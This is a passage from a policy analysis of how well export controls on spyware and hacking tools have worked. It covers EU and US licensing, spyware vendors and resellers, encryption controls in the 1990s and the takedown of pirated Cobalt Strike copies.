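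The catch-all could be useful for products that fall just below the technical thresholds on the list. Bromley and Maletta mention reports that some companies' digital forensics tools, which extract data from seized devices, needed no licence for this reason. But by September 2025 they had found no reports of an authority or exporter using the catch-all. Five member states had used a broader option to require licences for unlisted items by October 2024, and nobody had used a procedure for extending the controls to the whole union.

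Authorities may have acted without publicity, and some exporters may have quietly dropped doubtful sales. But the design also gives exporters little reason to come forward. A European company may sell an unlisted product freely until somebody raises a concern, and raising one itself puts the sale at risk. The European Commission did not publish guidelines on the warning signs until October 2024, three years after the regulation took effect. By contrast, an American exporter of a listed tool needs a licence unless it qualifies for an exception. ACE also relies on the exporter's honesty, but a seller can't show that the exception applies without having asked who the customer is.

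### What the exemptions fixed and what they cost

The American exemptions solved several problems that critics described in 2015. The administrator at a foreign subsidiary who wants to test her 3,000 devices can get the tool from headquarters without waiting for a licence. A Chinese graduate student can learn to write exploits in an American laboratory, because ACE covers deemed exports to people from D:1 and D:5 countries who are not acting for a government. An Iranian student may still need a licence, because the exception excludes nationals of embargoed countries.

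BIS expected about 170 new licence applications a year nationwide. Google had predicted that it alone would need thousands of licences under the 2015 proposal. Both figures are forecasts by interested parties, but even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the exemptions removed most of the burden.

The 170 applications come from two sources, one much firmer than the other. Export records for 2020 showed 980 shipments, worth about $39.1 million, under the existing entries that the rule affected. Of these, 120 shipments worth about $1.9 million went to D:1 or D:5 countries, and BIS assumed that all 120 would need a licence. Those entries also cover ordinary telecommunications equipment, so the 980 shipments are not a count of hacking tools.

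No such records existed for the new entries on intrusion software. BIS started with $55.7 billion of American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services in 2019. It assumed that 12.1% of this, about $6.7 billion, needed licences under the export rules, because that was the share for exports in general. At $40,000 per shipment, that is about 168,000 shipments. BIS then estimated that 0.6% of them, or 1,010, would qualify for ACE and that 0.03%, or 50, would need an application. It did not show how it arrived at the last two percentages, and the result depends almost entirely on them.

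BIS put the total cost at $2,520 a year, based on 170 applications at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour. This covers the time spent on forms but not the time spent working out that a sale needs no licence, which is what most exporters will now be doing. Spending one hour checking each of the 1,010 exempt shipments, at the same wage, would cost $30,300, twelve times the official total. One commenter called the estimate a gross underestimation. BIS replied, correctly, that nobody had supplied data for a better one, but its own data were hardly better.

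The rule is complicated enough that BIS's guide to it answers 34 questions. Several of the 12 comments on the 2021 version said it was too complex, and some people found its double negatives confusing. BIS rewrote the double negatives and corrected two of its own mistakes. It had accidentally deleted an entry on software for law enforcement, and had worded the Israeli exception so loosely that police could receive any controlled tool and anybody could receive digital artifacts.

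Some defenders still face burdens beyond paperwork. One company warned that it would have to check whether researchers and bug bounty hunters worked for a government before talking to them, and that this would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because governments in group D could otherwise get controlled items through people acting for them. Commenters also wanted the exemption for disclosure to cover information that helps prevent attacks in general. BIS refused to widen it but said that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' techniques or the names of vulnerable products, had never needed a licence.

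In the earlier formula, the exemptions greatly reduce the share of defenders whom the control wrongly blocks. They only slightly reduce the harm it prevents, as long as the exempt customers are rarely attackers. That seems a reasonable assumption about banks and hospitals, and an exporter can check whether a customer is a bank far more easily than it can check what the customer intends. AI companies that vet users before giving them access rely on similar checks. The drawback is that the rule sorts customers by category, so an honest electronics manufacturer in China has to apply for a licence while a nearby hospital does not.

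The exemptions also help only people who know they qualify. Google employs export lawyers who can work through the country groups and the encryption rules. Grant Willcox, the British student, had no such help and held back work that a much simpler rule already allowed him to publish.

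## Whether spyware sellers and buyers went elsewhere

Exempting defenders makes an export control less burdensome, but the control still achieves little if the governments it is meant to block can easily get spyware another way. A seller can move to a country with more lenient licensing, or a refused customer can switch to another seller. Public evidence about sellers is much better than about buyers because companies, unlike intelligence agencies, appear in business registers.

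### A concentrated industry

In 2025 Bromley and Maletta counted the companies that make surveillance tools for police and intelligence agencies. They started from earlier studies of the industry, then read the companies' websites and brochures. They included a company only if it described such a product itself or if two independent sources did. They assigned each company to the country where it mainly produced its tools and where export controls would most likely apply, ignoring sales offices and subsidiaries.

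This gave them 188 companies in 31 countries. Only 43 of the companies, in 18 countries, make spyware. Of these, 25 (58%) are in three countries, with 11 in Israel, nine in Italy and five in India. The rest of the 188 make other equipment, such as devices that intercept mobile phone calls or systems that help phone companies comply with wiretap orders.

A concentrated industry is easier to control because fewer governments have to agree. Three governments license more than half of the world's known spyware makers. Some larger states can write spyware for their own agencies, but Bromley and Maletta think most states have to buy it. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, a 2024 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that at least 80 countries have bought spyware.

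If Israel, Italy and India stopped all spyware exports, 18 makers in 15 other states would remain, which limits what the three governments could achieve. Any of those makers could take on many new customers if it had the staff to train them and a steady supply of new exploits. How much the customers lost would depend on the quality of the remaining products, but a count of companies doesn't measure quality or sales. NSO Group, the Israeli firm behind the phone spyware Pegasus, has sold to 14 of the 27 EU member states, but it counts the same as a firm with one client.

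According to Bromley and Maletta, 95% of the 188 companies are in states that apply the export controls in the Wassenaar dual-use list. The only spyware makers outside those states are two in China. The states differ more in how they use the list. Forty-three have committed to using export controls to prevent human rights abuses with such tools. These states are home to 68% of all the companies but only 20 of the 43 spyware makers, mainly because Israel and India have not joined them. A buyer whom one of these states refuses can therefore turn to another country that has export controls but will grant the licence.

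These counts probably miss some suppliers. Bromley and Maletta warn that there are more sources on companies in Europe and North America than on those in China and Russia, where Western governments have the least influence. The companies in the Atlantic Council's study were also concentrated in Israel, Italy and India, but this does not independently confirm the SIPRI count, which used that study as one of its main sources. The Atlantic Council's researchers also started with firms that journalists and human rights groups had already exposed.

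### Licences and denials in the European Union

EU figures are a rare record of what licensing offices did with the 2013 entry. The table shows the figures, which Bromley and Maletta compiled from European Commission reports. The denials cover all listed surveillance tools, not just intrusion software.

| Year | Licences for intrusion-software items | Denials for all surveillance tools |
|---|---|---|
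| 2015 | 7 | Not available |
| 2016 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 13 | Not available |
| 2019 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 20 (applications) | 37 |

The last row counts applications instead of licences, and only 14 member states supplied data for that year, so the rise from 11 to 20 doesn't show that exports grew.

Only the 2017 figures break down denials by type of tool. That year, officials issued 13 denials and 16 licences for intrusion software. If each denial and each licence represents one decision, they refused about 45% of the intrusion-software exports they ruled on. For mobile phone interception equipment, they issued 20 denials and 168 licences, a refusal rate of about 11%. Licensing offices evidently treated intrusion software with more suspicion than other surveillance tools.

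It is harder to say what the denials prevented. One licence can cover a single sale or, as Hacking Team's did, sales to dozens of countries. Some licences may have been for advanced penetration-testing tools. The figures also leave out sales that needed no licence. Member states reported only two licences or applications for digital forensics tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them. Bromley and Maletta suspect that many of these products fall below the list's technical thresholds.

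A licence also does not mean that the export was harmless. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had let the firm Intellexa export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. A European Parliament committee found that Greece had also facilitated an export of Predator that ended up with the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia accused of war crimes.

Between 2016 and 2019, the number of intrusion-software licences fell from 25 to eight. Officials may have become stricter, companies may have applied for fewer but broader licences, or customers may have started buying from Israel. The published figures include refusals but not what the refused customers did next, which we would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

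### Hacking Team

Italy's treatment of Hacking Team shows how much depends on the type of licence. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* reports that in late 2014 the economic development ministry, concerned about human rights, used a catch-all power to require a licence for every export by the firm. The company had good contacts in the government and the security agencies, and warned them that this could destroy it. EU-wide controls on such products took effect in January 2015. In April the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it export without asking each time but required it to report the destinations. The firm therefore had more freedom under the EU controls than under the catch-all requirement that preceded them.

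The Help Net Security article *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* reports that the licence covered 46 countries and was due to run until April 2018. The countries included Canada and Japan, but also Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. Ministry sources said an advisory committee had found the list consistent with the public interest at the time, but nobody has published the criteria the committee used.

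Hackers published the company's files and more than a million of its emails in July 2015, but the ministry left the licence in place for another eight months. It revoked the licence at the end of March 2016, after an Italian student, Giulio Regeni, had been tortured and killed in Egypt, one of Hacking Team's customers. The technology news site Motherboard quotes the ministry as referring to "changed political situations", which many observers took to mean Egypt.

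After the revocation, Hacking Team could still sell anywhere in the EU without permission and apply for individual licences for other countries. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that the company expected to get them. Its chief executive, David Vincenzetti, reminded staff that they had already worked under the same restriction between October 2014 and April 2015. The firm had never exported to all 46 countries. The ministry told Motherboard that it knew of exports to seven of them in 2015: Brazil, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Lebanon, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. If the ministry approved most applications, the main effect was extra paperwork. Privacy International welcomed the decision but pointed out that little prevented the authorities from approving them.

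The breach makes it very hard to measure how the revocation affected the company's business. Motherboard described Hacking Team as struggling to survive even before it lost the licence. An intelligence agency that stopped using the company's product in 2016 may have been unable to get a licensed copy, or it may have stopped trusting the company after the breach exposed its email. Nobody has published figures that separate the two effects.

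The company survived. An investor based in Switzerland bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. Its founders had been proud that it was Italian, and the Atlantic Council notes that it remained essentially Italian while other spyware firms spread across several countries. In 2025 its chief executive was still explaining customers' behaviour to the press, saying that one had misused an outdated version of the company's malware.

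Hacking Team cancelled its contract with Sudan under pressure from United Nations investigators, who were monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur and had asked about the company's dealings there. Predator spyware later reached the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia. This is not a clear case of displacement, because years had passed and the militia may not have been the earlier customer. But it shows that losing one European supplier did not keep commercial spyware out of Sudan permanently.

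### New names and new addresses

FinFisher is the best example of a seller that moved. Bromley and Maletta cite reports that, after the controls on intrusion software were introduced, it transferred its spyware work to offices in states outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. They add that other companies in the field stayed and tried to comply. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw advantages in being subject to export controls, including the chance of more political and economic support from its government.

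In 2025, ten years after the EU's controls took effect, 16 of the 43 spyware makers were in EU member states. This suggests that the controls did not drive the industry out of Europe, but the count can't show how many firms left, because there is no comparable count for 2013. Companies also have a commercial reason to stay, because the EU's dual-use rules don't require a licence to send spyware between member states. Those rules let a firm in Milan or Nicosia sell to 26 other governments without one.

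The Atlantic Council studied the market more broadly than SIPRI, tracing the owners, investors and partners of spyware firms as well as the firms. Its 2024 dataset contains 435 entities in 42 countries that were active at some point between 1992 and 2023, including 49 vendors, 95 investors and 179 individuals. The Council found that companies often changed their names, set up branches in other countries and lost staff who then founded competitors. Two former NSO employees and a former military official founded QuaDream, an Israeli maker of phone spyware.

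Only about one in seven of the vendors changed their names, though the changes have attracted a lot of attention. Candiru changed its name four times and is now called Saito Tech. A new name can mislead an investor or a bank and makes a researcher's work harder, but it doesn't put the company beyond the reach of its own government. It also didn't protect Candiru from the United States, which listed the firm together with its other names in 2021. Candiru had stopped changing its name by then, so the listing can't have prompted the changes.

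New locations matter more, because export law depends on where a company is. In 2017 QuaDream set up a company in Cyprus, InReach, to sell its products. In 2024 Atlantic Council researchers quoted a court filing in which QuaDream said that InReach's sole purpose was to promote QuaDream's products within the European Union. In *Mythical Beasts*, a later Atlantic Council study of middlemen, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) instead write that InReach promoted the products outside Israel to bypass the EU's export rules.

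The first explanation is more convincing. EU export rules apply to goods that leave the EU, so an Israeli company that wanted to avoid them would have had no reason to open a subsidiary in Cyprus. A subsidiary there would have helped it reach European customers, because once the product was in Cyprus, InReach could pass it on to other member states without another EU licence. Either way, a single export to a subsidiary may give a seller access to many buyers whom the first licensing office never examines.

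### Middlemen

Resellers and brokers offer a way round controls without the spyware company having to move. A reseller buys a finished product, sometimes adapts it or adds training, and sells it on under its own contract. A broker more often deals in single components, such as exploits. Roberts and colleagues interviewed people who work in the industry or study it, and concluded that middlemen had enabled sales that export controls or trade bans would otherwise have prevented.

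Their main example is Bangladesh, which bans trade with Israel. In 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought equipment from Intellexa's subsidiary Passitora through Toru Group, a Swiss company that operated from the British Virgin Islands. These purchases show that a chain of companies can hide where a product comes from. They are weaker evidence about export controls, because in 2018 the resellers helped Bangladesh get around its own ban. Similarly, ten companies resold spyware in Mexico, where NSO's Pegasus reached government buyers under misleading contracts. Some of these companies had been reselling spyware there since at least 2011, before any of the controls existed, so they can't have entered the business to evade them.

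People in the industry told Roberts and colleagues that each broker typically adds 10% to 15% to the price of an exploit, so three brokers in a row would raise it by 33% to 52%. A reseller charged Poland's anti-corruption agency nearly $1.5 million on top of the price of Pegasus. According to the interviewees, such mark-ups put the best products out of reach of smaller states and agencies. Resold tools also tend to be older, which makes them easier to detect and less effective. Buyers forced by a control to go through middlemen may still get spyware, but they pay more for a worse product. In the earlier formula, this means that fewer buyers switch and the substitute is worse, so displacement is incomplete. The evidence for this is anecdotal, however, and a rich government will hardly notice the extra cost.

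A buyer refused spyware might also choose another kind of surveillance. Police who can't hack a dissident's phone remotely can arrest her, seize the phone and extract its contents with a forensic tool. The Atlantic Council leaves open how well such tools can replace spyware. They may work quite well against a dissident who lives at home, but they are almost useless against one who has fled abroad.

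### American listings and sanctions

From 2021 the United States put direct pressure on foreign spyware companies. That November it added NSO and Candiru to its Entity List for developing and supplying spyware, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). It also listed one company in Russia and one in Singapore. In July 2023 it added four companies from the Intellexa group, based in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

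NSO's entry on the Entity List requires others to get a licence before they export American-controlled products to the company. It therefore affects what NSO can buy, whereas an ordinary export control requires a company to get permission for its sales. Moving to another country doesn't take a company off the list.

Other US measures added to the pressure on spyware vendors. In 2023 President Biden prohibited US agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant threat to national security, which closed a valuable market to some vendors. In 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa companies and people associated with them, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. The State Department also announced visa restrictions, which it had applied to 13 people by April.

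Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit the American measures with a significant impact on the companies. They cite a Bloomberg report from November 2022, a year after the listing, about the "drastic measures" NSO was taking to survive. But Bloomberg blamed a "global scandal" in its headline, and the listing was only part of that scandal. In July 2021 news organisations had published the Pegasus Project, a large investigation of how governments used NSO's spyware, and WhatsApp was suing NSO over attacks on its users. A US court later awarded $168 million in punitive damages in that case.

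NSO's behaviour is better evidence that the listing hurt it. The company tried to get off the list, which it wouldn't have done if the listing made no difference to its business. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that the US government had turned it down. NSO's attempt doesn't show how many customers it lost, or whether they went to a competitor.

Two other Israeli companies got into serious difficulty although they were not among the firms that the United States listed in 2021 and 2023. Equus Technologies lost customers and investors after Google exposed its spyware in 2017, and changed its name to MerlinX. In April 2023, days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft published research on its spyware, QuaDream announced that it was closing, although it was still registered as a company the following year. Publicity can evidently damage a spyware firm that has not been listed. Governments usually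 list firms that researchers have already exposed, so it is difficult to know how much of the damage to a listed firm comes from the listing.

Candiru's case suggests that a listing doesn't permanently ruin a company. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) reports that the American company Integrity Partners invested in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after the United States listed it. The Entity List restricts exports to a company but doesn't in itself forbid investment in it, so this is more accurately a gap in the rule than an enforcement gap, as the paper calls it.

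The pressure didn't deter American investors in general either. The number in the dataset rose from 11 to 31 in a year, which made the United States the largest source of investors in the sample. The whole dataset grew to 561 entities in 46 countries, but only four of the 130 additions were vendors, and many were older companies or people whom the researchers had not found before. Graham and colleagues also assumed that a company was still active in 2024 if they found no evidence that it had closed. The dataset therefore probably counts some closed companies as active, and it can't show that the industry as a whole was unaffected by the sanctions.

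### Israel's shorter list

Israel's response to the Pegasus scandal could have mattered more than anything the United States did, because Israel licenses more spyware makers than any other country. *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021), an article in the financial newspaper Calcalist, reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The remaining countries were mainly in western Europe and North America. The list no longer included Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, all of which had reportedly bought tools from NSO.

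The ministry did not fully confirm this. Reuters' *Israel slashes list of countries that can buy cyber tech* (2021) notes that Calcalist did not disclose its sources. According to The Siasat Daily, an Indian newspaper, the ministry said only that it took "appropriate steps" when customers violated licence terms, and did not confirm cancelling any licences. Calcalist dated the new list to the beginning of November, the same time that the United States listed NSO. The two may be connected, but the reports don't establish that one caused the other.

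If the report is right, 65 countries lost access to the largest group of suppliers at about the same time, which would be the best opportunity yet to see whether buyers switch to other suppliers. Some of the 65 had probably never bought spyware from Israel, and those that had may have kept using copies they already owned. Others could have turned to sellers in Italy or India or, in the Emirates' case, to one of two domestic makers. Israel publishes no data on its licences, and none of the studies of the market tracks these countries' purchases before and after the change.

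### Europe with the controls and America without

From January 2015 to March 2022, the EU required licences under the 2013 entry and the United States did not. This difference might serve as a natural experiment. If the controls drove sellers away, spyware companies should have moved from Europe to the United States, and if they drove buyers away, American companies should have taken customers from European ones.

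But the United States had hardly any companies that could have gained them. Only one of the 35 American makers of surveillance tools in the SIPRI count makes spyware. American firms also faced controls, because older encryption rules already covered many of the products. A European firm would have gained little by moving to the United States to escape its licensing office, and a customer whom Italy refused would more likely have looked to Israel, which had adopted the 2013 entry immediately.

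The timing causes further problems. Italy imposed its own controls on Hacking Team before the EU rules took effect and relaxed them afterwards. The Hacking Team breach came six months into the period, and the Pegasus Project came seven months before its end. The EU published at least some licence figures, but the United States did not publish its own in enough detail to identify spyware. One can safely conclude little more than that Europe's controls did not create a large American spyware industry.

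A better test would follow the refused customers. Someone with access to the records could take the 13 exports of intrusion software that EU governments denied in 2017 and compare what each customer bought over the next few years with what it had wanted. Thirteen cases would give only a rough answer, but EU governments already share their denials with one another, so they could begin without collecting new data. No published study appears to have done this or otherwise measured the rate of displacement for spyware.

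Bromley and Maletta nevertheless conclude that export controls and sanctions have had "significant results". They mean partly that governments now agree on which tools are dangerous, keep records of who sells them and can prosecute companies that export without permission. These are real achievements even if spyware sellers and buyers went elsewhere. But the evidence doesn't show that the measures have significantly reduced how much spyware repressive governments have.

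The opposite claim, that the controls were pointless because everyone went elsewhere, has even less support. FinFisher reportedly moved and Bangladesh found resellers, so some displacement has probably happened. But Hacking Team lobbied hard against having to apply for individual licences, and NSO tried to get off the American list. Neither would have had much reason to do so if avoiding the restrictions had been easy and free. The available evidence would look much the same whether other suppliers replaced a fifth of the blocked sales or four-fifths.

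## Tools with free or foreign equivalents

Many security tools are easier to replace than spyware. A government refused by one spyware firm has to find another willing to sell, while someone refused one of these tools can download a free program or buy an ordinary foreign product. These tools are more like open-weight AI models than spyware is, and there are better figures on the effects of restricting them.

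### Why the law exempts published software

The US Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its 2021 rule that published software is not subject to its export regulations, so the sender doesn't have to check whether an exception such as ACE applies. The free Metasploit framework therefore needs no licence, even when it is sent to a ministry in Beijing, while a proprietary product that does the same things may need one.

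One reason for exempting published software is freedom of speech. To test the regulations, an engineer named Philip Karn asked officials to rule on a cryptography textbook containing complete programs and on a diskette with the same programs. In 1994, they decided that the book could be exported freely but the diskette needed a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, courts in California and Ohio later allowed challenges to the rules to proceed and held that encryption source code is protected speech.

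A ban on publishing would also be very hard to enforce. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of an expert committee's study of cryptography policy, points out that a disk with encryption software on it looks like any other disk, and that one copy taken abroad can be copied any number of times. In March 1994, the State Department apparently accepted that an American website could offer encryption software if the name of the file or its directory changed every few minutes. The site had to display the current name next to a notice that the software was for American and Canadian use only, so a foreign user who ignored the notice could have downloaded the file with almost no delay.

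The exemption for published software limits what a control on proprietary tools can achieve. Refused customers, whether attackers or defenders, can always use the best published tool, so the control denies them only what the proprietary product adds, such as technical support or better ways of avoiding detection. The minimum quality of their substitute rises whenever somebody releases a better free tool.

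The exemption is also awkward because it is most lenient towards releases that leave the supplier with the least control. A company has to check its customers if it keeps its code private but not if it publishes everything, even though publishing means it can never again refuse anybody. Requiring a licence to publish would probably be worse, since it would restrict speech and take free tools away from defenders who can't afford commercial ones.

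### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In the mid-1990s, American companies usually had to limit mass-market software to 40-bit keys to export it without a State Department licence.

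The main purpose of US export controls on encryption was to keep foreign communications readable to American intelligence agencies. According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials knew that they would gradually lose this ability whatever the government did, but they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption. They also wanted to see products before export, which let them learn about and influence new designs.

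Opponents of export controls argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere, and relied heavily on a survey that the company Trusted Information Systems had begun in 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated it at George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999). They counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain made 139 and Germany 104. They also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed such products.

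Hoffman and colleagues classed at least 167 of the 805 products, about one in five, as strong because they used Triple DES, IDEA, Blowfish, RC5 or CAST-128, which all support longer keys than the 56 bits of the older DES standard. The team asked for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, but found most of the new products by searching the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, which took part in the industry's talks with the government on encryption, paid for some of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, a security company. These interests are a reason for caution, but the team listed the products in an appendix, so opponents could check the count.

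Judging a product's strength by its algorithm is a more serious weakness, because a careless design can make a good algorithm useless. The National Research Council committee examined brochures and manuals from the earlier survey and found many such designs. One product from New Zealand used Triple DES only if the user typed a key of more than eight characters, and it would accept a key of a single character. An Israeli product had a "super-password" supplied by its maker. A Danish product used DES but restricted the characters so much that many users would have keys of less than 40 bits, which is weaker than what American companies could export.

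Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be about the same quality on average, based on foreign products that Network Associates' laboratory had bought or downloaded. The committee also had no reason to think that American stand-alone encryption programs were safer. It cited an amateur reviewer who had opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

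### Available encryption and encryption in use

The larger difference was between stand-alone encryption programs and encryption built into other software. In 1996 very few foreign companies offered built-in encryption, and the United States accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales. People who never think about eavesdroppers won't install a separate encryption program, but they will use encryption if their browser does it automatically. So even good foreign programs didn't hinder American intelligence when its targets hadn't installed them.

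Foreign companies eventually began to fill this gap too. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German firm that broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market. Baltimore Technologies, a London company, sold WebSecure, which sent a browser's traffic through its own programs using 128-bit keys. Customers could therefore keep their American browser and replace only the encryption that the export rules had weakened.

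The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated what all this would cost the United States. Its lower figure was $35 billion over five years, according to Gillogly's *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (1998), a mailing-list summary of a newspaper article. McCullagh's *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (1998), a news item forwarded to the same list, gives an upper figure of $96 billion. Adding key escrow, a system in which a third party keeps copies of users' keys for the authorities, would raise the total to $140 billion. The extra $44 billion is almost $9 billion a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that key escrow would cost consumers between $200 million and $2 billion a year. The institute either included many more costs or overestimated them.

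Even an accurate figure for lost sales would not show whether the controls worked. A foreign bank that didn't buy an American product may have bought Brokat's instead, or it may have gone without strong encryption, which was the purpose of the controls.

The government maintained that many foreigners were not using encryption. Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the National Security Agency, told Congress in July 1999 that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. She warned in her written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (McNamara, 1999), that lifting the controls immediately would speed up the use of encryption by many foreign adversaries. Her agency had an obvious interest in keeping the controls, but it was also best placed to know how much traffic it could read.

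The National Research Council committee had no such interest, and it concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. However, it noted that few people in the United States used encryption either, although they could legally buy any product. Indifference may therefore explain much of the low use abroad. The committee thought that the controls and indifference were probably both responsible. It also noted that major powers designed their own encryption, which export controls couldn't prevent.

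The controls affected Americans indirectly. Selling two versions of a product was expensive, so companies often sold the weak one at home as well. Netscape sold Americans a boxed browser with strong encryption, but most of them downloaded the free version, which had to be weak because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, and many American users would never replace it. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed sales of encryption within the United States, where no law restricted them.

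Officials also doubted that the United States could keep up the controls alone. William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls, told Congress that such policies "without a multilateral approach have little chance of success". In *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1999), he welcomed a December 1998 agreement in which Wassenaar members ended the blanket exemption for mass-market encryption software and set a 64-bit threshold. The agreement made the controls less unilateral, but the United States relaxed its own rules a little over a year later.

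From 14 January 2000, the United States let companies export encryption products of any strength to private customers almost anywhere after one technical review. Governments could also buy products made for the general public. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), from the office now called BIS, explains that a second change in October let companies export to the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they notified the government. Ruohonen and Kimppa credit the EU with ending the old system when it abolished controls between its members in 2000. This fits the October change, which the United States made to keep in step with Europe, but the larger US relaxation came earlier, in January.

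The Bureau of Export Administration still thought the controls could be "very effective" despite foreign products, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most of the other countries that could make it were friendly. Outsiders could not use the foreign availability test to check this, because President Clinton had excluded encryption from it, saying that the facts could reveal classified information. By the 2000 fiscal year, the system mainly gave the government information about exports. Officials approved 842 licence applications that year, worth about $1.9 billion, and denied nine, worth about $3 million.

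### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial penetration-testing tool that dates from 2012 and provides command and control. Criminals also use it, mostly in older copies with the licence checks removed. According to Microsoft, attackers used such a copy in 2021 against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Over two years, hackers tried to infect about 1.5 million devices with pirated copies.

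Careful selling could not solve this problem, because the criminals used pirated copies. In April 2023 Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, to stop the use of these copies. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, Microsoft's investigators had previously disrupted the servers behind one malware family at a time, but now wanted to make the pirated tool itself unusable. The partners filed lawsuits and asked hosting companies to shut down servers. ITPro reports that they also seized more than 200 malicious domains. In July 2024, according to SecurityWeek, Europol announced that it had taken down nearly 600 Cobalt Strike servers.

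In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that "dwell time", apparently the time before a server goes offline, had dropped to less than a week in the United States.

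The two figures may partly describe the same thing, because ITPro says the 80% refers to copies observed daily. Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week and each runs for five weeks. On any given day, an observer would find 500. If takedowns shorten each server's life to one week, the observer would find 100, a fall of 80%, even though criminals are setting up as many servers as before. Having to replace servers much more often is a real nuisance for them, but Fortra's figure doesn't show that 80% of the criminals gave up the tool.

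Spamhaus, which tracks criminals' servers and has no stake in Cobalt Strike, counts every command-and-control server it finds over six months. This reduces the problem, since a server counts even if it soon disappears. Its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) reports that misuse of Cobalt Strike fell by 41%, while the total number of servers fell by only 6%. This suggests that the campaign was having an effect even before Europol's operation.

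The table shows what happened next, using data from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update July to December 2025* (2026) and *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026). Sliver and Havoc are free, open-source frameworks with functions similar to Cobalt Strike's. AsyncRAT and Remcos are remote access trojans, programs for secretly controlling someone else's computer.

| Servers found | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
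|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 4,107 | 3,451 | 1,110 |
| Sliver | 1,177 | 1,904 | 3,008 |
| Havoc | 458 | 515 | 357 |
| AsyncRAT and Remcos | 3,289 | 4,736 | 3,668 |
| All types | 17,258 | 21,425 | 14,952 |

Cobalt Strike was still the most common type in 2025, after Fortra announced success. Its steepest fall, 68%, came in the first half of 2026, when Sliver overtook it. Spamhaus leaves open whether disruption, a change in criminals' tactics, or both caused the fall.

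Between the first and last columns, Cobalt Strike lost 2,997 servers and Sliver gained 1,831, or 61% as many. Some of Sliver's users may be new criminals who never had Cobalt Strike, and some former Cobalt Strike users may have moved to trojans, so the 61% is not necessarily a displacement rate. The change during 2025 looks most like simple substitution, since Cobalt Strike lost 656 servers and Sliver gained 727. Over the whole period, the three frameworks' combined server count fell by 22%, compared with 13% for all types of server, so perhaps not everyone who gave up Cobalt Strike moved to Sliver or Havoc.

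Other trackers also found criminals using a wider range of tools. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that RedGuard, Ligolo and Supershell gained ground in 2025, though Cobalt Strike remained the leading offensive tool. Cobalt Strike's share fell partly because Recorded Future had started to detect more of the other tools. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers Brute Ratel, a commercial competitor of Cobalt Strike, and a newer framework called AdaptixC2. Brute Ratel did not make Spamhaus's top 20 in either of the last two periods, so it had fewer than 70 servers in early 2026 unless Spamhaus undercounts them. Most of the visible growth came from Sliver, which anyone can download for free.

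None of these counts shows whether there were fewer attacks. The total number of servers rose by 26% and then 24% in 2025, before falling by 30% in early 2026, but one server can control a single victim or hundreds. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) identified 215 vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting in the first half of 2026, up from 161 a year earlier. However, attackers exploit vulnerabilities to get in, and they use Cobalt Strike mainly once they are inside. There is good evidence that many criminals changed tools, but hardly any that the campaign reduced the number of victims.

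### How the cases compare

The table compares the three cases. The first row is based on reasoning about the rules, because nobody has measured how many refused customers turn to free testing tools.

| Restricted tool | Quality gap | Switching cost | Time gained | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
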